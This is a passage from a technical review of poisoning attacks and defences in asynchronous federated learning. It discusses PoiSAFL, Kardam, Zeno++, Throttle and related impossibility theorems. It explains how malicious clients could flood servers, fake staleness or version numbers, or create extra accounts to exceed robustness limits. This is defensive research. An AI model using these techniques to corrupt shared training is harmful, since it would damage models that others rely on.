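| FLARE | Similarity in one layer | 22.9 (21.8) | 16.3 (22.8) | 21.6 (46.5) |
| AFLGuard | Distance from the server update | 17.6 (0.2) | 15.7 (0.4) | 14.1 (7.7) |
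| LFR | Performance | 47.8 (0.6) | 11.0 (0.2) | 30.1 (18.7) |
| Efilter | Entropy | 48.4 (4.9) | 14.2 (1.8) | 35.6 (8.6) |
| Sageflow | Performance and entropy | 28.2 (0.9) | 11.0 (1.1) | 17.2 (1.1) |

PoiSAFL got past all eight defences, including the four that use a trusted dataset. Accuracy often fell further when clients had different kinds of data. With norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST, it fell by 78.5 points, to the level of guessing. But under AFLGuard on GTSRB, the loss in accuracy shrank to 8.2 points with such data, barely more than the 8.1 that LIE caused.

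The gap between PoiSAFL and the other attacks is hard to interpret because PoiSAFL's clients reported more often. They supplied 38% of each batch, compared with roughly 20% for the other attacks, whose clients reported at their natural speeds. Pang and colleagues give this as one reason the other attacks did so little. Some of PoiSAFL's advantage must come from the more frequent reporting, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the malicious models' design.

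Tests that left out one stage at a time are better evidence that the design matters. The attack did little against AFLGuard without the scaling stage, and had almost no effect on LFR, Efilter or Sageflow without the stage that limits the loss. Staying inconspicuous also weakens the attack somewhat. An attacker that knew the defence could skip the stages it did not need, and on Fashion-MNIST it then reduced accuracy to about 10% under five of the eight defences. Accuracy fell least under AFLGuard, by 38.4 points.

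The attack is inconspicuous only in that its individual models pass the server's checks. A server that tested the global model would see accuracy collapse. The attack ran for the last 50 rounds of training, so the results do not show how quickly the model would have recovered after it ended.

### More attackers, longer delays

When Pang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 40%, PoiSAFL ruined the model under every defence they tried. Reporting speed makes this less surprising. By the same calculation as before, those 40% supply about 62% of each batch. Malicious clients supply more than half of a batch once they exceed about 29% of all clients, and beyond that point a median cannot protect the server.

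The researchers also varied the maximum staleness and found that the attack did more damage at 6 than at 3, and still more at 9. They attribute this to greater inconsistency among honest models, which fits the theory. But the attacker's share of each batch could also explain the result, because a higher maximum means slower honest clients, which report less often. If training times were evenly spread in each setting, that share would have risen from about 29% at a maximum of 3 to 38% at 6 and 44% at 9.

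The PoiSAFL paper first argues against semi-asynchronous training with an experiment in which the slowest 20% of clients are malicious. Label flipping and sign flipping did more harm there than in fully asynchronous training, where slow clients have little influence. But PoiSAFL's clients all report at top speed, so the experiment does not establish that PoiSAFL would do less harm to a fully asynchronous server.

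### Possible countermeasures

Pang and colleagues discuss two defences against their attack but did not test either. One is for the server to compare only some of the parameters, since PoiSAFL controls the overall distance but not the distance in each part of the model. They warn that this might also reject honest stale models. Results against FLARE give some indication of how well it would work, because FLARE already compares only the layer before the output. Against FLARE, PoiSAFL did not lead the other attacks in three of five settings, but it still lowered accuracy by 15 to 29 points.

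The other idea is to limit how many fresh models enter each round, for example by drawing a random sample from every level of staleness. This would reduce the advantage of reporting constantly, but it would also discard work from the fastest honest clients. Pang and colleagues expect it to hurt accuracy when nobody is attacking.

Later defences have not necessarily been tested against PoiSAFL. Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL against ten attacks, but PoiSAFL was not one of them. They list it among the defences for semi-asynchronous training, although it is an attack.

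### Lying about the model version

PoiSAFL exploits other clients' delays. Attackers might also exploit their own delays, real or faked, but this is supported mostly by argument rather than experiment.

A malicious client could claim a false version number. FedBuff gives staler updates less weight, so a client that passes off an update of staleness 99 as fresh raises that update's weight tenfold. *FedPSA* (2026) notes that asynchronous methods still measure staleness mostly by time, typically as the gap between version numbers. Some methods take the version number from the client. Synchronous training has a similar problem, because the standard method gives more weight to clients with more data. *BackFed* (2025) points out that malicious clients can exaggerate the size of their datasets, so its experiments weight all clients equally.

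The simplest lie is to misreport which model version a client started from, and the server can prevent this by keeping its own records. In Papaya, as Huba and colleagues describe it, the server records each client's starting version and drops any client whose staleness exceeds a limit. But the server cannot verify that the client used that version. A client could download the newest version, ignore it and send an update computed long before, and the server would count that update as fresh.

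It is unclear whether an attacker would gain much by lying to get extra weight. If the server takes a plain weighted average, a client with a tenth of the normal weight can make its update ten times larger to compensate. Extra weight matters only if the server also limits the size of updates. Even then, PoiSAFL's clients get full weight by replying quickly, without lying.

### When the server favours slow clients

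Some systems do the opposite of dampening and give slow clients more weight, so that fast ones do not dominate the model. Clients then have a reason to look slow. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *FedStaleWeight*, try to remove this incentive. If client i reports at rate rᵢ, its share of all updates is

pᵢ = rᵢ / (sum of all clients' rates)

They give its updates a weight of 1/(n·pᵢ). A client's influence is its weight times its share, which is always 1/n, however often it reports. The server estimates the weight from the client's average staleness:

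weight = (buffer size × average staleness + 1) / n

With ten equally fast clients and a buffer of one, each client has an average staleness of 9 and a weight of 1. A client that slows to half speed has a staleness of 18 and a weight of 1.9. It now sends one update in 19 instead of one in ten, so its influence is still a tenth.

The server also has to rescale the weights in each buffer so that they sum to 1, which changes the balance slightly. Ma and colleagues show that slowing down then reduces a client's influence if there are enough clients. For example, with a buffer of 10, a client ten times as fast as all the others gains nothing by slowing down, by their formula, if there are more than about 900 clients. With 100 clients, it has the most influence at about a third of its speed, but the gain is only around 4%.

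This analysis covers selfish clients that want more influence on average. It assumes that no client can report faster than its hardware allows, but an attacker can skip the training and reply at once. An attacker may also prefer one heavily weighted update at the right moment to the same influence spread over many rounds. In the paper's algorithm, the client sends its version number with each update, so a client could gain much more influence by lying about it if the server trusted that number. Suppose 91 equally fast clients share a buffer of 10, and honest updates have an average staleness of 9 and a weight of 1. A client that always claims a staleness of 99 gets a weight of 10.9. It controls 55% of the step when the other nine updates in the buffer are honest, and it still reports as often as everyone else. Nobody seems to have carried out such an attack, and a server that kept its own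 version records would block it.

### Waiting for a wider limit or a better moment

A filter may also let a late worker's update change more. Gao and colleagues' filter, like Kardam's, divides the change in a worker's update by the change in the model since that worker's previous update, and rejects the update if the ratio is unusually high. If the model has moved twice as far, the worker's update can change twice as much before the filter rejects it. An attacker could therefore raise its own limit by waiting. SecureAFL applies a median of the accepted update and estimates of the other clients' updates, which should reduce the benefit of waiting.

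Their convergence guarantee also weakens as delay grows. It allows for a lasting error, one part of which grows with the square of the longest delay. This is an upper bound, and it does not prove that an attacker can cause that much error.

Removing workers that are often late would take away these options, but the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes how hard it is to exclude malicious stragglers while being fair to clients that are simply slow.

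An attacker could also time its updates to arrive just before training ends, as the scheduling attacks do, or when a buffer holds few honest updates. A backdoor may not need such precise timing. *STAIN-FL* (2026) planted backdoors in a system that detects unusual events in surveillance video. Under ordinary federated averaging, in the setting the paper calls sparse, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack stopped. The attack reduced accuracy on clean data by only 1.66%. *STAIN-FL* lists clients that adapt their timing to the state of training as future work, and the literature still seems to lack a backdoor attack in which the attacker chooses how stale its updates are.

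## Is protection possible at all when delays have no limit?

Protection is impossible if the server's only information comes from the workers, honest workers can be arbitrarily late, and one worker can contribute without limit. Damaskinos and colleagues published this theorem alongside Kardam. They did not state the first condition explicitly, but the theorem fails without it.

### The theorem and its proof

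The theorem covers any form of distributed SGD. If delays have no maximum and a scheme does not limit how many gradients in a row it accepts from one worker, the scheme cannot be Byzantine-resilient, even if only one worker is Byzantine. A scheme is Byzantine-resilient if the gradient of the loss at the current model shrinks to zero with probability 1, whatever the Byzantine workers do.

The proof is short. Suppose the Byzantine worker is faster than all the others. Because honest delays have no limit, the attacker may deliver any number of gradients before any honest worker delivers one. The server accepts them all, so the attacker alone determines how the model changes. Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack.

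The proof assumes that the server will accept harmful gradients. Two situations show why the server can't avoid this. Let the true loss be x²/2, as in the first section, so the best model is x = 0. The attacker behaves as if the loss were (x − 5)²/2. Whenever it reads a model x, it sends x − 5, and the model moves to 5, where the true gradient is 5 instead of 0. Now suppose the loss really is (x − 5)²/2 and the same worker is honest, so 5 is the right answer. The server receives the same messages in both situations, so no scheme can reach the right model in both.

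In practice honest gradients do arrive eventually, but an attacker can still poison the model. Damaskinos and colleagues assume a standard kind of learning rate, which shrinks over time but whose values add up to infinity. Suppose the rate is 1/t at step t and the server caps the length of every gradient at 1. After 1,000 steps, an attacker needs about 1,700 gradients in a row to push the model a distance of 1. After a million steps it needs about 1.7 million, which is still possible if nothing limits how many of its gradients can arrive in a row. An honest gradient that arrives after the first 1,700 moves the model back by less than 0.0004, and the attacker can then continue.

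### Does the theorem also follow from consensus?

Damaskinos and colleagues add a second argument, from distributed computing. In the consensus problem, several machines each propose a value and must all agree on one of them. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this in an asynchronous network if even one machine may crash. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that a resilient SGD scheme with no limit on successive gradients could be used to reach consensus, so no such scheme can exist.

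This argument is only a sketch, though Damaskinos and colleagues call it another proof. It is one sentence long and doesn't explain how the machines turn their proposals into gradients or how they read a single decision off the trained model, which a proof would have to do.

The 1985 impossibility result for consensus looks hard to apply here because it assumes that any machine may crash, including one acting as the server. This setting includes a server that never fails, which makes the 1985 version of consensus easy. Every machine sends a proposal, and the server announces the first to arrive.

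*Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by an overlapping group, describes Byzantine SGD as easier than consensus, even when some servers are Byzantine too. If the learning problem is easier, the impossibility of consensus does not carry over to it. The paper's system, ByzSGD, keeps several copies of the model that must stay close to each other but need not be identical. ByzSGD is not a counterexample to the theorem, though, because it uses at most one gradient per worker at each step.

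Consensus matters more for the assumption that the server is reliable. Damaskinos and colleagues suggest ensuring this with state-machine replication, in which several copies of the server process the same updates in the same order. Agreeing on that order is a consensus problem, so without a limit on delays it needs randomness or some assumption about timing, but the flooding proof doesn't depend on replication or consensus.

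### What the server knows

Zeno++ does not limit how many gradients in a row it accepts from one worker, how long workers' delays can be, or how many workers can be Byzantine. Xie and colleagues nevertheless prove that it converges, up to an error that depends on the learning rate and the quality of the server's data. Read literally, the theorem seems to rule out such a result.

The Zeno++ server can tell the two situations above apart because it holds clean data. At x = 1 the attacker sends −4, but the server's own gradient is close to +1, so the server rejects the update. An attacker can still flood this server with gradients, but the server accepts only those that point in a roughly useful direction.

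The theorem therefore also needs the premise that the server has no information of its own about which directions are good. This holds for the system Damaskinos and colleagues describe, where the server only collects gradients, but they state the result for any distributed SGD scheme. The impossibility proof by Otsuka and colleagues in the first section similarly covers only rules that use no side information.

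However, clean data don't guarantee progress. The convergence result for Zeno++ is stated in terms of the number of accepted updates, not elapsed time. If the honest workers send no updates and the attackers send only useless ones, the server rejects them all and the model doesn't change.

### Where the one-third limit comes from

A server without clean data has to compare the workers with each other, and unlimited delay restricts how many of them it can hear from. Up to f Byzantine workers may never reply, and the server cannot tell a silent worker from a slow one. If it insists on more than n − f replies, it may wait forever. But the f workers it gives up on may all be honest. In that case the n − f replies include all f attackers and only n − 2f honest workers. Honest workers are then in the majority only if

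n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f

With n = 10 workers and f = 3 attackers, the server waits for seven replies, and at least four are honest. If honest workers send +1 and attackers send −59, as in the first section, the median of the seven is +1. With n = 9 and the same f, the server can wait for only six replies, and three may come from attackers. The median is then the average of the two middle values, −59 and +1, which is −29. The attackers can move this median as far as they like by changing what they send.

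Synchronous training needs only n > 2f, because every honest worker replies in time. It can therefore tolerate three attackers with seven workers instead of ten. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) gives the matching limit, stating that robustness is generally not feasible once half the workers are Byzantine.

The same arithmetic appears in ByzSGD, which waits for at least 2f + 1 gradients and at most n − f. With f = 3, it needs at least seven gradients, so ten workers are just enough. With nine workers, it can wait for at most six, so no setting works. ByzSGD handles unlimited delay by discarding gradients that arrive too late for their step. This avoids stale updates, but a worker that is always slow never contributes. In tests, the asynchronous version had a throughput overhead of 28% to 220% over ordinary TensorFlow,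 though some of that came from running several servers.

The counting so far shows only that majority rules fail. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proved that when n ≤ 3f and workers hold different data, no asynchronous method can guarantee a result close to the honest average. The paper studied training without a server, but its lower bounds also apply when there is a trusted server.

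In an example with nine workers, three are Byzantine. The server has received differing values from three honest workers and the same value z from all three attackers, but nothing from the other three honest workers. It can't wait for more replies, because the silent workers might be the Byzantine ones. It also can't rule out that the workers reporting z are honest, the other three that replied are Byzantine, and the silent three are honest workers that also hold z. In that case all honest workers would agree on z, so z would be the only acceptable answer. The server therefore has to return z, which can be any value the attackers choose.

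This argument holds only if honest workers can send different gradients. If they always sent the same one, the server could wait for f + 1 matching gradients, and n > 2f would be enough. Gradients from different data or random batches don't match exactly, so this method doesn't work in ordinary training.

### How far off the answer can be when data differ

Attackers can still influence the result when their share of the workers is below the one-third limit. Suppose three of ten workers are Byzantine, one honest worker holds the value 0, and the other six hold 1. Three of the workers holding 1 are late, and the attackers all report 0, so the server receives four zeros and three ones. It would receive the same reports if every honest worker held 0 and the three ones came from attackers, so it must output 0, even though the honest average is 6/7.

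El-Mhamdi and colleagues generalise this example. If h = n − f is the number of honest workers, no asynchronous method can guarantee an error smaller than

(2f / h) × (largest difference between two honest values)

For synchronous methods the limit is f/h, half as large. With ten attackers among 100 workers, the limit is 0.22 times the largest difference for asynchronous methods and 0.11 times for synchronous ones. In training, the values are gradients, so the model may stop at a point where the average honest gradient is not zero. The bound disappears if all workers draw their data from the same distribution. For that case, the paper gives a method that can make the gradient as small as the user wants, provided n > 3f.

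### What restores protection, and what it costs

The theorem suggests capping the number of successive gradients from one worker. Colluding attackers can get around a cap on each worker by taking turns, so Kardam's frequency filter limits groups of workers, so that any 2f + 1 gradients accepted in a row include at least f + 1 from honest workers. When most honest workers are slow, the server has to reject gradients from fast workers and wait. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that this can force workers to report in rotation, which loses much of the benefit of asynchrony.

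Otsuka and colleagues limit weight instead of numbers. In their method, Throttle, a worker's first gradient in a round has weight 1/n, and later ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q is greater than 1. However many gradients a worker sends in a round, its total weight stays below

1/n + 1/(q − 1)

With 25 workers and q = 1.5, that weight is 2.04, or 51 times the weight of a worker that reports once. With q = 11, it is 0.14, or 3.5 times the weight of such a worker. Throttle can accept an endless run of gradients from one worker and still limit the damage, which suggests that the theorem is about total influence rather than the number of gradients.

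The mathematical guarantee is weak when q is small. If b workers are Byzantine and no honest gradient is longer than G, the bound on the squared gradient includes a lasting error of order

θ × (b·G / (q − 1))²

where θ is the share of the total weight that comes from first replies. With 25 workers, five attackers and q = 1.5, θ cannot fall below 1/51, so this term is at least about 2G². The squared gradient can never exceed G² under the same assumptions, so the guarantee says nothing in this case. A larger q tightens it but makes training more synchronous. Momentum, which averages each worker's gradients over time, reduces errors caused by random batches in synchronous methods. It would not remove this one, which persists even when honest workers compute exact gradients.

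Throttle did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST while five Byzantine clients supplied between 33% and 94% of all updates. Throttle's accuracy stayed high under flooding that badly damaged several other methods. But an ordinary attack called Empire, which sends a reversed and enlarged version of the average honest update, cut its accuracy to about 60%, while two competing methods that use momentum reached 94% and 96%.

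Throttle handles flooding better than other kinds of attack because a round ends only when every client has replied. Under the same rule, a Byzantine client that never replies would keep the round open while the weights of the other clients' gradients shrank towards zero, and training would stall. The server could drop clients that miss a deadline, but that amounts to assuming a limit on delay.

Some guarantees assume a limit on delays, usually on staleness. Staleness is the number of times the model has changed since a worker read it, so an attacker can raise it without slowing anyone down. If an honest worker takes one second to compute an update and the attacker sends 1,000 accepted updates in that time, the honest update has a staleness of at least 1,000. Otsuka and colleagues object to bounded-delay assumptions because these assumptions rule out such flooding in advance.

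The size of the limit matters too. If staleness never exceeds τmax, any τmax + 1 consecutive updates include at least one from each honest worker. With seven honest workers and a limit of 9, at least seven of every ten updates are honest. If the limit is 1,000 instead, attackers could supply 994 of every 1,001 updates.

A server that enforces the delay limit by discarding older updates makes things worse, because a flood of updates then pushes honest workers over the limit and excludes them. Pausing until slow workers report would avoid this, but the server would again have to wait for them.

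Dahan and Levy assume that the attackers' share of updates stays below one half throughout training, and that each worker's delay stays within a fixed multiple of its own minimum. But the training procedure does not enforce the limit on the attackers' share, and the single fast attacker in the first section's example would exceed it.

A server with clean data needs no limit on the workers, but it has to obtain that data. Xie and colleagues suggest getting it from a trusted third party, or from a group of trusted workers who upload some of their data with noise added for privacy. The clean data must also resemble what the workers hold. The lasting error in Xie and colleagues' guarantee grows with the average squared difference between the gradient on the clean data and the true gradient.

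Per-worker limits also require reliable identities. Suppose seven honest workers train with one attacker, who opens four accounts. The server then has n = 11 workers, of which f = 4 are Byzantine, so n is less than 3f = 12. A single machine breaks the one-third limit once it has half as many accounts as there are honest workers. A per-worker cap also gives each account its own allowance. In Throttle, the error term grows with the square of the number of Byzantine accounts if q and θ stay the same, so going from one account to ten makes it 100 times larger.

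ByzSGD and *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* both assume that machines can verify who sent a message and that attackers cannot create extra identities. These assumptions are reasonable for servers in one company's data centre, but harder to ensure in a public network of phones. A limit on the attackers' combined share of updates doesn't depend on how many accounts they have, because dividing the same updates among more accounts leaves the total unchanged. Zeno++ doesn't use identities.

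## Can the server catch poison by how sharply a worker's gradients change?

The server can catch crude attacks by checking how sharply a worker's gradients change, but this test also rejects many honest updates and lets some harmful ones through. Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues presented as the first asynchronous SGD method to cope with Byzantine workers, relies on this test. It needs no data on the server and adds little computation, because most of its checks compare single numbers instead of whole gradients.

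Each gradient must pass two filters before the server weights it by its staleness and applies it. The Lipschitz filter rejects gradients that change too sharply, and the frequency filter limits how often the same workers can contribute.

### The Lipschitz filter

Nobody knows the true Lipschitz coefficient of a real network's loss, so Kardam estimates it from the workers' reports. For each worker it computes

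worker's coefficient = size of (its new gradient − its previous gradient) / size of (model it read this time − model it read last time)

For the loss x²/2 again, an honest worker that reads x = 1 and later x = 0.4 sends +1 and then +0.4. The gradient and the model both changed by 0.6, so the coefficient is 1. If the worker turns malicious and multiplies its second gradient by −10, it sends −4, and its coefficient is 5/0.6, or about 8.3.

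The server sorts the n coefficients and uses the (n − f)-th smallest, which is the (n − f)/n quantile, as its cutoff. At most f of the values come from attackers, so the cutoff always stays within the range of the honest workers' coefficients, even if attackers lie about their own.

For the gradient under test, the server computes a different coefficient. It compares the gradient with the last one it accepted, whoever sent that, and divides by the model's last step:

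tested coefficient = size of (arriving gradient − last accepted gradient) / size of (last change in the model)

The server rejects the gradient if this number exceeds the cutoff. When Damaskinos and colleagues calculate how many honest gradients pass, they ignore the difference between the two coefficients and give each worker a single one. The next example also uses one coefficient per worker.

### How attackers push honest workers out

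Suppose there are ten workers and f = 3. The seven honest workers have coefficients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The three attackers keep theirs at 0.1 by sending almost the same gradient every time, however the model changes. In order, the coefficients are

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, **1.1**, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5

The cutoff is the seventh value, 1.1. The filter accepts all three attackers and four of the seven honest workers, and rejects the honest workers at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. If all workers report equally often, attackers supply three of every seven accepted gradients, or 43%, although they are only 30% of the workers.

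A cruder attack, with coefficients of 50, would have done less harm. The attackers would have been at the top of the list, the cutoff would have been 1.5, and every honest worker would have passed.

The slowdown theorem puts limits on this loss:

(n − 2f)/(n − f) ≤ share of honest updates that pass the Lipschitz filter ≤ (n − f)/n

For n = 10 and f = 3, the limits are 4/7 (57%) and 7/10 (70%), so the example is the worst case. (The paper defines the share as a fraction of all updates delivered, which would make it 4/10 here. The lower limit is correct only if the denominator counts honest updates alone.)

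The upper limit applies when nobody is attacking. The filter always cuts off the top f coefficients, so a server that sets f = 3 as a precaution loses 30% of its honest work, compared with 10% at f = 1. The slowdown of less than f/n stated in the abstract holds only without attackers. In the example, the loss is 3/7, or 43%.

The filter also rejects some workers' updates more often than others'. Damaskinos and colleagues note that it will reject updates from fast workers that reach a sharply curved part of the loss before the others, and from slow workers that are still reporting from one after the others have left. They also assume that all workers draw data from the same distribution. In federated learning, a client with unusual data might always have a high coefficient, and the filter could then exclude it permanently.

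### The frequency filter

A worker can still pass the Lipschitz filter by sending an endless run of smooth but useless gradients. Kardam therefore keeps a list of the workers behind the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient arrives, the server adds its sender to the list and rejects the gradient if any group of f workers now appears more than f times in total.

The attackers are one such group and can fill at most f of the 2f + 1 places, so most accepted gradients are honest. But the server does not know who they are, so it has to apply the limit to every possible group.

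Read literally, the rule requires all 2f + 1 successive gradients to come from different workers. Suppose f = 3, so the list has seven places, and worker A appears twice. A and any two other workers on the list then take up at least four places, which is more than the three allowed, so the server rejects the gradient. The same argument works for any f, because a worker that appears twice and f − 1 others together take up at least f + 1 places. The paper describes the filter as limiting a single worker to f gradients in a row, but for f = 3 the rule allows each worker only one in seven.

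With n = 3f + 1 workers and f silent attackers, exactly 2f + 1 honest workers remain, and each must contribute before any can contribute again. If six of seven honest workers take a second per gradient and the seventh takes a minute, the server receives about 361 gradients a minute and accepts seven, rejecting 98%. Synchronous training would also use seven gradients a minute, all of them fresh.

In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues concede that workers may end up reporting in rotation, but they leave open how far the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training. Bouhata and colleagues call it too harsh outright.

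The slowdown theorem does not account for these losses. If ten equally fast workers report in random order and f = 3, the senders of the last six accepted gradients have to wait, so the frequency filter rejects 60% of the gradients it receives. If the Lipschitz filter before it passes 70%, only 28% of honest gradients would reach the model. The frequency filter's losses disappear only if workers report in a nearly fixed rotation.

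The two filters can also work against each other. Damaskinos and colleagues argue in their proofs that silent attackers cannot stop training because at least 2f + 1 honest workers remain, but this holds only when the frequency filter is used alone. In the example with ten coefficients, suppose the attackers stop sending once their values of 0.1 are on record. The cutoff stays at 1.1 and four honest workers pass it, but the frequency filter needs seven different workers. If the coefficients never changed, training would stop. Real coefficients vary from one minibatch to the next, so the excluded workers would probably get through occasionally, and training would be very slow rather than stop.

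### Weighting updates by age

Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a dampening function Λ(τ), which is 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as the staleness τ rises. An earlier method, DynSGD, uses 1/(1+τ). Damaskinos and colleagues prefer an exponential, exp(−ατ), where α sets how steeply Λ falls.

| Staleness τ | 1/(1+τ) | exp(−0.2τ) | exp(−0.5τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
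| 12 | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.0025 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.0003 | almost 0 |

They compared these functions on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with simulated staleness averaging 12 with a standard deviation of 4. Training diverged without dampening. The exponential with α = 0.2 converged faster than DynSGD's function, while α = 0.5 slowed training because it gave many updates almost no weight. With much longer delays, DynSGD's function did better because the exponential weights had become tiny. The results were similar on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The right function depends on how stale the updates will be, which has to be estimated in advance.

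The theory gives little help with that choice. For an exponential of this simple form to beat 1/(1+τ), the paper's condition requires α to be greater than 1/e (about 0.37) and at most ln(τ+1)/τ. At τ = 12 that upper limit is 0.21, so no α meets both requirements. The paper satisfies them by putting a root of τ in the exponent, but the functions it tested do not have one.

There is a second mismatch, in the learning rate that the convergence proof uses. For a step that combines M gradients, the rate is

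γ × M / (sum of the M gradients' weights)

In fully asynchronous training M is 1, so the rate is γ/Λ(τ). The server multiplies the gradient by Λ(τ), so the two factors cancel and a stale gradient counts in full. The experiments can't have used this rule with M = 1, because the choice of dampening function would then have made no difference.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Byzantine resilience, as Damaskinos and colleagues define it, requires the gradient to shrink to zero. Their convergence theorem gives much less:

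average squared gradient over T steps ≤ (terms that shrink as T grows) + (σ√d + K·D)²

K is the true Lipschitz coefficient of the loss, d is the number of parameters, and σ measures the noise that random minibatches add to each component of a gradient. D is the radius of the region in which the model eventually stays. The last term, which the paper gives in expanded form as dσ² + 2DKσ√d + K²D², does not shrink however long training lasts.

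The last term of the theorem's bound is also large. For the loss x²/2, K is 1. If the model stays within 10 of zero, D is 10 and the squared gradient is at most 100. The last term is (σ + 10)², which is at least 100, so the bound would hold even for a model that stayed at x = 10 forever.

A separate result concerns direction and is more informative. It requires n > 3f + 1 and applies after an initial period. From then on, the accepted gradients point on average within an angle of the true gradient whose sine is roughly

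σ√d / (size of the true gradient)

If the noise is half as large as the gradient, the angle is about 30 degrees. If they are equal, the angle is 90 degrees and the result no longer guarantees progress. Since the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, this guarantee ends before training is finished. Without attackers, SGD can get past this point with a falling learning rate because its noise averages out to zero, but an attacker's error need not average out.

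The proof starts from the frequency filter, which ensures that the server accepted an honest gradient recently. The Lipschitz filter limits how far each later gradient can move away from that one, in proportion to the model's last step. As the learning rate falls, the steps shrink, so attackers should be able to deviate less and less.

Two parts of this argument look doubtful. The proof uses K as the limit on change, but K describes the true gradient, and Kardam measures noisy ones. Two minibatches give different gradients even when the model has not changed. Dividing that difference by smaller steps makes the measured coefficients larger, so the cutoff rises as the steps shrink, and the room left for attackers does not necessarily disappear. The proof also assumes that an accepted honest gradient equals, on average, the true gradient at the current model. A stale worker's gradient instead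 matches, on average, the true gradient at the older model the worker read, and Kardam puts no limit on how old that model may be.

### What the original experiments measured

Damaskinos and colleagues used ten workers with f = 3, one fewer than their condition n > 3f + 1 requires. Most runs had no attackers, and in those Kardam dropped 19.6% of gradients with the exponential function and 27.9% with DynSGD's function, both below the 30% that the slowdown theorem predicts. The work spent computing the dropped gradients was wasted, but Kardam needed no more model updates to converge.

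Those low figures suggest that the frequency filter rejected few gradients. Random arrivals would have raised the loss to 72%, so the simulated workers probably reported nearly in rotation, or the code applied a looser rule than the printed one.

The paper tests Kardam against one attack, in which three of the ten workers sent their gradients multiplied by −10. Kardam filtered out all of these gradients, but the paper does not give the model's accuracy under the attack or the share of honest gradients that Kardam also rejected. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so resilience has to be proved, and experiments should measure how much the defense degrades training. This is fair, but it relies heavily on a theorem that proves less than the paper's own definition of resilience requires.

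### Other groups found far more honest gradients rejected

Xie and colleagues compared Kardam with Zeno++, using ten workers, random delays up to a fixed maximum, and the same attack with a factor of −10. They found that Kardam blocked all the malicious gradients but also nearly all the honest ones. WikiText-2 is a language-modelling dataset drawn from Wikipedia.

| Task | Attackers | Longest delay | Honest gradients rejected |
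|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 5 | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 10 | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 15 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 15 | 99.8% |
| WikiText-2 | 0, 4 or 6 | 10 | 99.9% |

At a false positive rate of 99.8%, the server uses one honest gradient in 500. On CIFAR-10 under attack, Kardam did worse than a server that trained alone on its own 2,500 images. Xie and colleagues concluded that nobody should use Kardam for distributed training.

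*BASGD* (2020), an early version of Yang and Li's paper on buffered training, gave Kardam an easier test. Only three of 30 workers were malicious, and they sent 10% of the gradients. Kardam rejected 51.12% of the honest gradients and 51.08% of the malicious ones. Its filters therefore gave no protection, because malicious gradients still made up 10% of those the server accepted.

One group found that Kardam caught all of the attackers' gradients, and the other found that it caught half. Both found that it also rejected many honest gradients. Both groups were promoting a competing defence, so neither had much reason to tune Kardam carefully.

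### Did the critics break Kardam's rules?

Xie and colleagues arguably tested Kardam outside the conditions it was designed for, and they partly acknowledge this. Kardam assumes that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 gradients the server receives in a row are honest. They attribute its poor results to this assumption, which their attackers violate.

That explanation is based on a misreading of the original paper. The frequency filter enforces the property on the gradients that the server accepts, and Kardam makes no such assumption about the gradients that arrive. If attackers send a long run of gradients, the filters should discard it, and it is not obvious why this would harm honest gradients.

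The number of attackers is a stronger basis for the reply. Four or eight out of ten is more than the third that Kardam allows, and the frequency rule cannot be satisfied in either case. With f = 4 it needs nine different workers in a row, but only six are honest, and the Lipschitz filter blocks the rest. With f = 8 it needs 17 different workers, and there are only ten. If Xie and colleagues set f to the true number of attackers, the printed rule would have halted training. The measured rates are slightly below 100%, so their code may have been a little more lenient. Their threat model also allows the set of Byzantine workers to change over time, which would corrupt the records that Kardam keeps on each worker. The attacked runs therefore show little about how Kardam behaves within its limits.

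The runs without attackers are much harder to dismiss, because they can't violate an assumption about malicious workers. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues set f = 2. The slowdown theorem predicts a loss of 20% for that setting, but they measured losses of 80.6% and 87.7%. Random arrivals would add to the loss through the frequency filter, but by the same calculation as before, the total would be only 52%. Yang and Li's result also meets the assumption, since a tenth of the workers is well below the limit of a third.

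The gap may come partly from the slowdown theorem treating two different coefficients as one. If minibatch noise dominates, all gradients have about the same length but point in unrelated directions, so any two differ by about the same amount. The server divides that difference by the length of a single model step to get the tested coefficient, and by how far the model has moved since the worker's previous report to get the worker's own coefficient. With ten equally fast workers, the model takes ten steps in unrelated directions between a worker's reports, which move it √10, or about 3.2, times as far as one step. A typical honest gradient would then score about 3.2 times as high as the coefficients that set the cutoff, and the server would reject it. Rejections bring the two coefficients closer, because the model then takes fewer steps between a worker's reports, but the coefficients still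 differ if it takes more than one.

This does not explain why Damaskinos and colleagues lost so few gradients with the same formula. They used a learning rate of 0.0015, while Xie and colleagues used 0.1, and the networks and delays also differed. Neither paper isolates the cause. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, the later journal version of Yang and Li's work, concludes that Kardam cannot resist malicious attack, but it cites Xie and colleagues for this and does not explain the discrepancy.

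### Why a small coefficient does not show that a gradient is honest

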